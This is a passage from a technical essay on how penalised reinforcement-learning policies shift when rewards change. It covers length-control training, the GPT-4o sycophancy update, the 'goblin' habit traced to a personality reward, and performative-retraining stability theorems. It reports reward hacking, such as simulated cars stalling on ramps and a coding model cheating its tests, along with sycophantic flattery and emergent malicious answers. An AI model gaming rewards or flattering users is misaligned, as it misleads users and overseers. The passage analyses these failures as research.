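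Average lengths came within about 3% of the target on mathematics tasks and within 20–40% on other tasks. Xu says that controlling length did not reduce reasoning performance, citing comparisons with S1, a method that forces a model to stop or continue at a set length, and with an earlier base model. A closer comparison is with the same model trained without the length penalty. Aggarwal and Welleck found that the model trained to hit exact lengths scored about 1% below that version, mostly because of one set of hard competition problems, while a variant trained to stay under a maximum length matched it.

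The experiment used only one penalty strength, so it can't show how steeply the policy's behaviour changes as the penalty increases. The developers also added the length request to every prompt when they introduced the penalty. Their purpose required this, but isolating the effect of the reward change would have required the same requests in the control run's prompts.

### Reasoning training and instructions

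Xu also cites evidence that training a model to reason makes it worse at following instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 420 mathematics prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. They tested four models before and after reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, and Xu reproduces the results.

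| Model | Prompts with all instructions followed | Instructions followed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% → 9.52% | 27.26% → 23.97% | 1.21% → 14.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% → 10.48% | 33.13% → 27.26% | 13.59% → 28.39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% → 8.33% | 23.33% → 21.31% | 18.91% → 24.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% → 7.85% | 23.53% → 22.62% | 20.68% → 32.61% |

Every measure of instruction-following fell, but most fell only slightly. The falls in the first column amount to 2, 23, 4 and 8 of the 420 prompts. The sampling error on each difference is about 2 percentage points, and only the fall for Qwen2.5-7B is more than twice that. Each comparison is between a model and its own starting point, and involves no second reward. The results support Xu's argument that training can erode a skill the reward doesn't measure, and the erosion looks more gradual than sudden.

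Rewarding a model for following one kind of instruction seems to reverse some of this. In the same benchmark, Aggarwal and Welleck's starting model followed all its instructions on 14.52% of prompts, and both of their length-trained versions did so on 19.76%. But without the added instructions, the starting model was more accurate, at 58.10%, compared with 53.81% for the version trained on exact lengths and 55.48% for the one trained on maximum lengths.

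A later benchmark, *ReasonIF* (2025), tests whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as which language to reason in. The best open model tested complied in fewer than 25% of cases. Because the benchmark tests finished models, it does not show how much of the problem reinforcement learning caused.

### Sudden shifts under a fixed reward

The clearest early evidence of sudden changes in behaviour comes from an experiment that varied the size of the network while holding the reward constant. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, managing blood glucose and playing a video game. They trained networks of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them on the intended one. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters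 as the smallest, depending on the task.

Larger networks did worse on the intended reward when trained on five of the nine rewards. In four of those cases, the decline came suddenly at some network size and the strategy visibly changed, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic task, the intended reward favoured short journeys, but the flawed reward measured average speed. Small networks merged their cars onto the highway, slowing other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, where they never got anywhere. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down.

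The reward never changed, so this isn't a discontinuity in Xu's sense. A larger network can represent or find policies that a smaller one can't, so the best policy it can reach may change suddenly as size increases. In a retraining test, a small model may therefore respond mildly to a reward change that would change a large one drastically. Agreement between the rewards is no safeguard either, since the flawed and intended rewards had a strong positive correlation in most of the tasks.

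Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by their distance from a trusted policy. They assessed each detector by how often it ranked a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would score 50%. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, scored 88.9% in one traffic task and 45.2% in the pandemic task. A detector based on the range of another distance over time scored 88.1% in the pandemic task but 57.1% in a different traffic task. A harmful policy may differ less from the trusted policy than a harmless one does.

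In the later simulations by Laidlaw and colleagues, penalties prevented most of the damage from flawed rewards. Wang and colleagues trained the language model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. The model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They describe this behaviour as increasing during training and mention no threshold, even though reversing a grader is about the largest reward change a developer could make.

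### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

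The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the effect. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs data, and called using thumbs-up data risky.

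OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model before release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch based on the user results.

OpenAI says each change looked beneficial on its own. Its usual process is to test many small adjustments separately and then combine them. The formula for the penalised optimum shows how this process can go wrong even though the policy changes smoothly with the reward. Suppose β is 0.05, a model gives a sycophantic response 0.25% of the time, and each of three changes raises the reward for sycophancy by 0.1 relative to the alternative. Each change then adds 0.1/0.05 = 2 to the log-odds of a sycophantic response. One change alone raises the rate to 1.8%,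 which a tester might miss or tolerate, but all three together raise it to 50%.

A developer can guard against this by retraining on the combined reward as well as on each change. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight rewards, or 40 runs with five seeds per reward. Comparing log-odds instead of rates takes less compute and would have given a warning in this example, since a rise from 0.25% to 1.8% multiplies the odds by 7.4.

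We don't know whether the real update worked like this. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights of the old and new reward signals, the strength of the penalty, or the rate of sycophantic responses before and after the update. It also doesn't describe a run that removed only the thumbs signal. Rolling back to an earlier model ended the problem without identifying the change that had caused it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode is good evidence that a revised reward can change a model's manner in ways its developers don't expect, but it doesn't show how large a revision that takes.

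### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a much odder case in more detail, tracing ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, its use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when the habit had become more obvious.

The source was a reward for training one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, called Nerdy. OpenAI compared responses that contained the creature words with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the responses that contained them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

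OpenAI doesn't say how much extra reward mentioning a goblin earned, but it could have been small. A 175% increase in a rare word's frequency multiplies its odds by about 2.75, which at the penalised optimum takes a reward advantage of just over β. If β is 0.001, an advantage of about 0.001 would be enough. Nobody reading the reward's specification would have noticed this advantage, because it came from how the reward scored playful writing and not from a rule about creatures.

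The habit also spread to prompts where the reward didn't apply. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. For a rare word, this means the log-odds changed by nearly the same amount, so the network behaved almost as if the bonus applied everywhere. The prompt-by-prompt bound is zero wherever the reward is unchanged, but a real network can exceed it because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

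Later training may have spread the habit further. OpenAI used some of the model's own outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions. A control run that starts from a model trained on such outputs would already have the habit, so both arms of a retraining test should start from weights and data that predate the reward in question.

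## When deployment changes the reward

The bounds so far assume that the new reward does not depend on the policy. In practice it often does, because a deployed policy can change what users like, what data its developers collect, or how other agents behave. The next training run then uses a reward that the previous policy helped to produce. This changes the policy, and deploying the new policy changes the reward again. For example, the thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update came from people who were already using ChatGPT.

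*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is optimal for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own deployment would produce.

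### A recommender trained on its own clicks

Suppose a recommender shows each visitor either a video or an article, and its developers retrain it on clicks every month. Let p be the probability of showing a video, and let d be the video's click rate minus the article's. The reference policy shows each half the time, so at the penalised optimum the odds of a video, p/(1 − p), are exp(d/β).

Users respond to what they see. In one version of the example, they form habits, and d becomes 0.2(p − 0.5). In the other, they tire of whatever they see most, and d becomes −0.2(p − 0.5). In both, the first policy shows videos 55% of the time, and each retraining finds the new optimum exactly.

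| β | Users | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Form habits | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | Get tired | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.503 | 0.5 |
| 0.025 | Form habits | 0.55 | 0.599 | 0.688 | 0.818 | 0.927 | 0.979 |
| 0.025 | Get tired | 0.55 | 0.401 | 0.688 | 0.182 | 0.927 | Alternates between 0.979 and 0.021 |

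At β = 0.1, each retraining halves the distance from an even split. At β = 0.025, the distance nearly doubles at first. If users form habits, the recommender ends up showing almost nothing but videos, though it would have ended up showing almost nothing but articles had it started at 45% videos. The result then seems justified by the click records, because users do click on videos more often, by 9.6 percentage points. If users get tired, the policy keeps swinging from one extreme to the other every month.

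### Why a strong enough penalty makes retraining settle

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants. The sensitivity ε (which in this section is not the optimality gap) limits how far the data distribution moves, in earth mover's distance, when the model's parameters θ move by one unit. The earth mover's distance is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness constant L limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit, and μ is the strong convexity constant.

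Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces after the deployment of θ. Take two deployed models, θ and θ′, and write x for G(θ) and y for G(θ′). Let f and f′ be the expected losses on the data that θ and θ′ produce. Since x minimises f, strong convexity gives

∇f(y) · (y − x) ≥ μ‖y − x‖²

Since y minimises f′, moving from y towards x cannot reduce f′, so

∇f′(y) · (y − x) ≤ 0

Subtract the second line from the first. The two gradients at y differ only because the data differ, so their difference is at most Lε‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing by μ‖y − x‖ leaves

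‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εL/μ) · ‖θ − θ′‖

If εL/μ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/μ. Exactly one stable model therefore exists, and retraining converges to it from any start. The argument is the same as for the single-retraining bound, except that the size of the change now depends on how far the last policy moved.

In the recommender example, the penalised loss has a second derivative of β/(p(1 − p)), so μ is 4β. The gradient changes one for one with d, so L is 1, and ε is 0.2. This makes εL/μ equal to 0.05/β, which is 0.5 at β = 0.1 and 2 at β = 0.025. The threshold is β = 0.05. (The theorem also asks for a gradient that changes smoothly with the parameters, which fails here when p is near 0 or 1, but the contraction proof doesn't use that condition.)

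The same calculation works for a language model with any number of responses. Suppose that moving the deployed policy by a TV of t changes the reward on every prompt by a span of at most s·t. The optimal policies for the old and new rewards then differ by a TV of at most s·t/(4β), so retraining settles if β is above s/4. At the widely used β of 0.001, this guarantee requires s to be below 0.004. For rewards between 0 and 1, it doesn't apply if replacing the whole policy could shift users' relative ratings of two responses by more than 0.4% of that range.

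Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. Strong convexity matters most here, because without a penalty the expected reward is linear. Without a penalty, user fatigue makes the recommender switch every month between showing only videos and showing only articles, even if fatigue changes the click rates by only one part in a million.

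When each round uses samples rather than the full distribution, the guarantee of Perdomo and colleagues requires ε < μ/(2L), half the threshold that applies otherwise, and ensures only that the model gets within a chosen radius of the stable one. The number of samples needed per round grows like 1/(ε × radius)^m for data with m dimensions. If ε and the radius are both 0.1 and the data has ten dimensions, that is 10²⁰ samples before constants.

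### A stable model need not be the best one

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable model lies within

2·L_z·ε/μ

of every performatively optimal one, where L_z limits how much the loss itself changes when a data point moves by one unit. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal when the data respond weakly or the penalty is strong.

A version of their coin example shows the difference. A forecaster announces that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the announcement makes the true probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The forecaster's loss is the squared error. Retraining sets each forecast to the true probability that the previous forecast produced, so it converges to 0.75, where the forecast equals the true probability. The expected loss there is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.833 is wrong, since it makes the true probability 0.767, but its expected loss is lower, at 0.1833. The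 higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected loss by more than the forecast's error adds.

With ε = 0.2, μ = 2 and forecasts between 0.5 and 1, L_z is 1, so the two forecasts can be at most 0.2 apart. They are actually 0.083 apart. Finding the better forecast is easy here but can be hard in general. Perdomo and colleagues show that when each model is judged on the data its deployment produces, the loss can be concave even if all the conditions for convergence hold, so gradient descent may not find the model with the lowest loss.

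### When the policy also changes what happens next

For an agent that acts repeatedly, deployment can change the transition probabilities as well as the reward. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to this case. It describes a policy by its visits d(s, a), scaled to sum to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. Training maximises the reward minus a quadratic penalty, (β/2) · Σ d(s, a)², which favours spreading the visits evenly.

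The short proof above fails here because it compares x and y on the same loss, which requires both models to be available in both environments. Under the balance condition, visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Suppose users of the recommender start out engaged, become bored with probability 0.05 at each step even under the best policy, and never recover. Under that policy, with γ = 0.9, the agent spends 69% of its discounted time with engaged users. If deployment raises the probability of boredom to 0.10, the highest possible share is 53%, so no policy can reproduce the old visits.

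Mandal and colleagues therefore work with the dual problem, as REPS does, and write h(s) for its unknown value in each state. The dual allows any values of h whatever the transition probabilities, because these appear only in the function to be minimised and not in the constraints. By their proof the dual is strongly convex, so the argument used above limits how far h moves between rounds. The formula

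d(s, a) = ( r(s, a) − h(s) + γ · E[h(s′)] ) / β

then turns this into a limit on the visits. Their theorem guarantees convergence to a stable policy if

β > 12 · S^1.5 · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transition probabilities to the visits.

With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.01, S^1.5 is 31.6, the bracket is 0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52, and (1 − γ)⁴ is 0.0001. β must therefore exceed 1.97 million. The constants 12, 2 and 5 agree with the last step of the proof. The threshold is this large almost entirely because of the transition term and the fourth power of the horizon.

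A penalty this large leaves the agent with almost no reason to pursue the reward. Suppose each state has four actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In any fixed environment, the optimal visits are the point of the feasible set nearest to r/β, so the reward can move them by at most √40/β, or 0.000003. Training can then raise the total discounted reward, which can be at most 10, by no more than 0.00002 over what the agent would earn if it ignored the reward. The policy is stable mainly because the incentives hardly affect it. Any strong penalty weakens the effect of incentives, and this one does so to an extreme degree.

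The requirement is far too strict if deployment changes only the rewards. The feasible set is then the same in every round, and the nearest-point description gives a much simpler proof, in which the visits move in each round by at most ε_r/β times as far as they moved in the previous one. Any β above 0.01 is enough, whereas the theorem still requires 76,000 when ε_p = 0.

If the transition probabilities respond too, the theorem may be too strong. The proof bounds the size of h by 3S/(1 − γ)², regardless of β. But with a single state, A actions and no reward, h has size β/(A(1 − γ)²), which exceeds that bound once β is greater than 3A. A huge penalty makes the agent spread its visits as evenly as the current transition probabilities allow, but the most even spread changes when those probabilities do, so the visits don't stay fixed. There is therefore reason to doubt that some β always guarantees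 convergence. A second theorem in the same paper, for an agent that takes one gradient step per round instead of retraining fully, does limit ε_p separately, to about 0.00000014 for 10 states and γ = 0.9.

The simulations by Mandal and colleagues converge with much weaker penalties. One agent steers a token across a grid, and a group of other agents can override its moves. A steepness setting controls how abruptly the group responds to the first agent's policy. At β = 1, retraining converged when the response was gentle but not when the steepness was 200. At a steepness of 10, it converged only when β was large enough, and it converged faster as β rose. Mandal and colleagues don't report ε_r or ε_p for the grid, so nobody can apply the formula to these runs, but the results suggest that a developer would learn more from a simulated loop than from the theorem.

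### Linear models, slow users and bad data

The requirement above grows with the number of states, so it is unusable for any large problem. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, assume instead that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a fixed list of features of each state and action. Their two conditions then depend on the number of features and how well those features distinguish different visits, and not directly on the number of states. β must exceed a threshold, as before, and the sensitivity of the transitions must also stay below a limit that doesn't involve β.

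If each state-action pair has its own feature, this theorem applies to the ten-state problem. With four actions per state and γ = 0.9, the limit on transition sensitivity is 0.0036. The earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.01, so the newer theorem doesn't guarantee convergence at any β, although the first theorem guarantees it above 1.97 million. If both sensitivities are 0.003, the newer theorem requires a β of only 0.28, while the first requires 592,000. The newer theorem is therefore a large improvement for environments that respond weakly, and it supports the suspicion that a penalty can't make up for transitions that respond strongly.

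*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) describes an extension by Rank and colleagues (2024) in which the environment adjusts gradually to the deployed policy, and a retraining method with delays between updates reaches a stable policy faster.

Suppose instead that tastes in the recommender example move only halfway towards their new level before each retraining, and β is 0.025. If users get tired, the monthly swings die out and the policy settles at 0.5, because the old tastes partly cancel the overreaction. If users form habits, the recommender still drifts to one extreme, but more slowly. A few months of small changes are therefore weak evidence that a loop is stable.

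The other extension, by Pollatos and colleagues (2025), finds a stable policy that is robust to corrupted data. Suppose users of the recommender form habits, and fake clicks add 0.02 to the measured advantage of videos every month. At β = 0.1, the first retraining on the fake clicks moves the policy by at most 0.05. But users get used to the extra videos, and the policy eventually settles at 0.597, almost twice as far from 0.5. In general, the loop can multiply the effect of a lasting error by up to 1/(1 − εL/μ), which becomes very large as β approaches the threshold.

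### Stuck at a uniform policy

Mandal and colleagues give a one-state example in which the stable policy is worse than another. In terms of the recommender, let q be the share of articles, and suppose articles earn clicks at a rate of 0.5 − 0.2q and videos at 0.5 + 0.2q, perhaps because an occasional article makes the videos feel fresher. With a quarter articles, the average click rate is 0.525. But videos earn more clicks than articles whenever q is above zero, so retraining without a penalty removes the articles. The resulting policy is stable, with a click rate of 0.5.

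A simulation by Chen and Huang shows the same problem with a penalty. It has 5 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and an entropy bonus with β = 0.5. The reward for an action is the probability the deployed policy assigns to it, so an action becomes more valuable as the agent uses it more. The transition probabilities also depend on the policy.

Retraining starts from the uniform policy and returns it unchanged each time. In the environment that this policy produces, every action gives a reward of 0.25 and leads to every state with equal probability. No action is better than another, so the entropy bonus makes the uniform policy optimal. A developer who tested for robustness by retraining would see no change in the policy.

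If the agent gives one action a probability of 0.924 in each state and splits the rest evenly, it earns a discounted reward of 17.1, compared with 5 for the uniform policy. It still does better with the entropy bonus included, with a total of 20.6 compared with 18.9. But the agent would have to concentrate on that action before it became worth choosing, and retraining optimises only for the environment that the last policy produced.

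Chen and Huang propose a method that accounts for the environment's response. It deploys many slightly different policies, measures how well each does in the environment it produces, and moves towards the best ones. They prove that the method gets as close as desired to the performatively optimal policy when the penalty is strong enough relative to the response. In the simulation, it outperformed retraining both with and without the entropy bonus.

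However, their proof doesn't cover that simulation. It relies on a policy being optimal whenever small changes to it bring no first-order gain, and the uniform policy meets that condition without being optimal. The method probably moved away from the uniform policy because it takes steps of a fixed size, however small the estimated gain. The run also took 802,000 deployments (401 rounds with 1,000 pairs of trial policies in each), which is feasible in a small simulation but not with real users.

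### Many agents responding to one another

In a mean-field game, such as one between drivers choosing routes, the distribution of a large population affects each agent's next state as well as its reward. The loop is similar to retraining. Each round computes the optimal penalised policy for the current distribution, then moves the population one step under that policy. An equilibrium is a distribution that a round leaves unchanged.

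*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* gives a threshold for β, which the paper calls the temperature. Three constants determine it. K limits how strongly the transition probabilities respond to the population and to an agent's own state and action, and R does the same for the reward. The third, ν, is the part of the next-state distribution that is the same whatever the agent does and wherever it is, as if each agent restarted from a common distribution with probability ν at every step. One round of the loop multiplies the distance between two populations by at most

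(1 − ν) + K + K·R·(1 + K/ν)/(ν·β)

The first term is the part of the old difference that survives a step. The second is the direct effect of the population on the transitions, and the third is the effect of the agents' changed policies. Only the third shrinks as β grows. For the sum to be below 1, K has to be below ν, and β has to exceed

K·R·(ν + K) / ( ν²·(ν − K) )

The table uses ν = 0.2 and R = 0.5, so rewards for a given population differ by at most 1. Under the theory, long-run values then differ by at most 5, which limits how strongly an agent can prefer one action to another at the threshold.

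| K | Lowest β | Largest odds between two actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.31 | 13 million to 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 0.19 | 93 | 1.06 to 1 |
| 0.2 or more | None | – |

If the environment responds weakly, a modest penalty guarantees a single equilibrium and still lets agents strongly favour some actions over others. As K approaches ν, the guarantee holds only for agents that choose almost at random. Once K exceeds ν, no penalty can provide the guarantee because, as in the linear theorem, the population alters the transitions directly, even if nobody's policy changes. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a population that fails it may still have only one equilibrium.

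## When the policy stays fixed and its incentives change

Developers often change the reward without changing the policy. For example, a company may start to judge a deployed model by a stricter standard, or learn that its users value something the training reward did not measure. Developers then need to know how well the old behaviour scores under the new reward.

### How much an old policy can lose

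Suppose π₁ is optimal for the old reward, with no penalty, and π₂ is optimal for the new one. Write V₁ and V₂ for a policy's discounted total under each reward. No single reward changes by more than δ, so the total of any fixed policy changes by at most δ/(1 − γ). Therefore

V₂(π₂) ≤ V₁(π₂) + δ/(1 − γ) ≤ V₁(π₁) + δ/(1 − γ) ≤ V₂(π₁) + 2δ/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because no policy beats π₁ under the old reward. Under the new reward, π₁ therefore falls at most 2δ/(1 − γ) short of the best total. If training left an optimality gap of ε, this bound grows by ε.

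This argument holds even at a tie, where retraining is least predictable. A bonus of 0.01 for one of two tied responses can make the unpenalised optimum switch completely to that response, but a policy that keeps giving the other response loses only 0.01. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the old policy loses at most 0.2, compared with a maximum possible total of 100 for rewards between 0 and 1.

A penalty tightens this limit when the change is small. Let both policies now be optimal under a KL penalty, in the one-step case, and compare their penalised scores under the new reward. By Dymetman's identity the old policy falls short by exactly β · KL(π₁ ‖ π₂). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for averages of exponentials, limits that KL to span²/(8β²), so

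shortfall ≤ span²/(8β) ≤ δ²/(2β)

In the business plan example, δ and β are both 0.1, the quadratic limit on the shortfall is 0.05, and the true shortfall is 0.038. Reducing δ to 0.01 lowers the quadratic limit to 0.0005, compared with 0.02 from the linear argument. The quadratic limit is the smaller of the two whenever δ is below 4β. At β = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the quadratic limit is 0.05 and the linear limit is still 0.02, so the penalty does not improve on the linear argument.

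### A floor under the reward

Another guarantee also covers large changes, provided that they follow a particular pattern. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive it for KL and several other penalties. In this section Δ(y) is the amount by which the reward for y falls, so the new reward is r − Δ and a negative Δ is a rise. (Earlier sections used the opposite sign.) With a KL penalty, the claim is that if

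E_ref[ exp(Δ/β) ] ≤ 1

then

E_π[ r − Δ ] ≥ E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The left-hand side is what the policy earns under the new reward. The right-hand side is J(π), its penalised score under the old one.

To prove this, call the average in the condition M, and multiply each reference probability by exp(Δ/β)/M. The results sum to 1, so they form a policy, and the KL from π to that policy is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[Δ]/β + log M

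KL is never negative, so E_π[Δ] ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · log M. When M is at most 1, the last term is zero or negative, and the claim follows. Training on J raises the floor, but the floor also holds for a run that stopped early, because the proof does not require π to be optimal.

In the business plan example at β = 0.1, the trained policy flatters with probability 0.405 and its floor is 0.530. The floor holds if 0.2 · exp(Δ_flattery/β) + 0.8 · exp(Δ_frankness/β) ≤ 1, where each Δ is the amount by which the reward for that response falls. If the reward for flattery falls, the reward for frankness has to rise enough to keep the total at or below 1.

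| Fall in reward for flattery | Smallest rise for frankness | Policy's reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.531 |
| 0.070 | 0.029 | 0.530 |
| 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.533 |
| 0.150 | 0.204 | 0.601 |
| 0.161 or more | No rise is enough | – |

The second row shows the worst case, where the policy earns only its floor. Both responses then earn 0.530, so the choice between them doesn't affect the policy's reward. Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference. In general, the worst reduction is β · log(π/π_ref). At the optimum, r minus this reduction is the same for every response, which is another form of the consistency condition of Nachum and colleagues.

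The developers' actual revision took 0.1 from flattery and added 0.1 to frankness. It satisfies the condition, and the fixed policy earns 0.560.

A stronger penalty covers more changes but guarantees a lower minimum reward. The reward for flattery can fall by at most β · log 5, which is 1.61 at β = 1 and 0.016 at β = 0.01. The guaranteed minimum is 0.521 at β = 1 and 0.584 at β = 0.01. The untrained reference policy earns 0.520 under the old reward, and no covered change can lower its average, because E_ref[Δ] is at most zero whenever the condition holds. At β = 1, training therefore raises the guaranteed minimum by only 0.001.

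For an agent that acts repeatedly, the condition has to hold in every state, so a rise in reward in one state can't compensate for a cut in another. The floor is the discounted total of reward minus penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this in a grid world where the agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the worst-case change cuts the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

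### Corrections that only take reward away

The condition rules out the kind of change a developer would probably care about most, such as removing the reward for an exploit. This is because M is above 1 at any β when no reward rises and some response that the reference can give earns less.

The proof still gives a floor in that case, J − β · log M. In the earlier example of a coding model that cheats on its tests, the reference cheats once in a thousand responses. At β = 0.1, the trained policy cheats 96% of the time and J is 0.314. When the developers cut the reward for cheating from 1 to 0, the same as for honest attempts, β · log M is also 0.314, so the floor is zero. The policy then earns zero, so the bound is correct but the penalty has given no protection.

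A chi-squared penalty handles rare exploits better. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the analogous floor for half chi-squared is J − E_ref[Δ] − Var_ref(Δ)/(2β). For the cheating correction, the two subtracted terms total 0.006, compared with 0.314 for KL. The chi-squared policy learned to cheat only 1.1% of the time, so the correction could take little reward from it.

Even when the condition holds, a policy can earn more than its floor and still earn far less than the best available policy. If the reward for a frank answer rose from 0.5 to 5.5, the policy would earn 3.52, well above its floor of 0.530, but a policy that was always frank would earn 5.5.

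The floor is also only a lower bound on the fixed policy's performance, and it does not limit how much retraining could change behaviour. Under the developers' revision, the fixed policy still flatters with probability 0.405 and stays above its floor, but retraining on the same revision would cut that probability to 0.084. A proof that regularised policies are "reward robust" in this sense is therefore not evidence that the next version of a model will resemble the current one. To judge that, a developer needs the bounds on how far the optimum shifts.

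### Which changes each theorem covers

Several papers derive results of this kind using an imagined adversary who picks the new reward to make the policy perform badly. The papers limit the adversary in different ways, and these limits determine which real changes each theorem covers.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, let the adversary choose any bounded reward but penalise it for departing from the original. With an entropy bonus, this penalty grows exponentially with the size of a reward cut divided by β. In a result they call striking, they prove that the optimal policy for the regularised objective is also optimal, without regularisation, for the reward the adversary chooses.

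For penalties such as an entropy bonus, the result is weaker than it sounds, because every policy is optimal for the adversary's reward, not just the regularised one. Husain and colleagues show that this reward has the form V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]. This is purely potential-based shaping with Φ = −V, so every policy, including one that acts at random, earns the same total from it.

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) work in the other direction, starting from a set of possible rewards and finding the penalty that makes training robust to it. If the vector of reward changes in a state can have any direction and a Euclidean length of up to α, the matching penalty is α times the Euclidean length of the policy's probability vector. This set does include changes that only take reward away.

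Their method also shows when no penalty is needed. If each reward can fall independently by up to δ, the worst case is that all of them fall by δ, which lowers every policy's total reward by the same amount. The matching penalty is therefore a constant, and the policy that is optimal without a penalty is already the most robust. A developer who knows only δ, and cares only about worst-case reward, has no reason to add a penalty.

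For KL regularisation, Derman and colleagues give a set of reward changes that depends on the policy. Each action's reward can fall by at most β · log(π/π_ref), and where that number is negative, the reward must rise by at least its absolute value. This set has the same worst case as Brekelmans and colleagues' set but covers fewer changes, because a larger rise in one reward doesn't permit a larger fall in another. The table applies three sets to the business plan example. The Euclidean set has a radius of 0.15 and is for a policy trained with the corresponding penalty.

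| Change to flattery, frankness | Brekelmans and colleagues, KL | Derman and colleagues, KL | Derman and colleagues, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05, +0.03 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| −0.10, +0.10 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| −0.15, +0.25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| −0.01, −0.01 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Whether a theorem covers the developers' revision in the second row depends on which paper they use, even when the KL penalty and the policy are the same. The larger KL set is better to use because its floor is the same.

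### The maximum-entropy case

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains a policy with an entropy bonus. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove a result about the method's robustness to changes in reward, but warn that it is "*not* robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on".

The warning comes from leaving out the reference policy. This replaces the average over actions with a sum, so the condition becomes Σ exp(Δ/β) ≤ 1. With two actions, an unchanged reward gives a sum of 2, which fails the condition. Cutting the reward for any action makes its term larger than 1, so the condition allows only reward increases. It also seems to imply that a larger entropy bonus could make a policy less robust.

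Brekelmans and colleagues resolve this by comparing entropy with KL. For k actions, an entropy bonus equals β · log k minus a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The policy never earns that constant as reward, but the entropy version includes it in the promised score, so every covered reward must be high enough to make up for it. Subtracting β · log k from both the score and the rewards makes the two guarantees identical. A stronger penalty then covers more changes, as one would expect.

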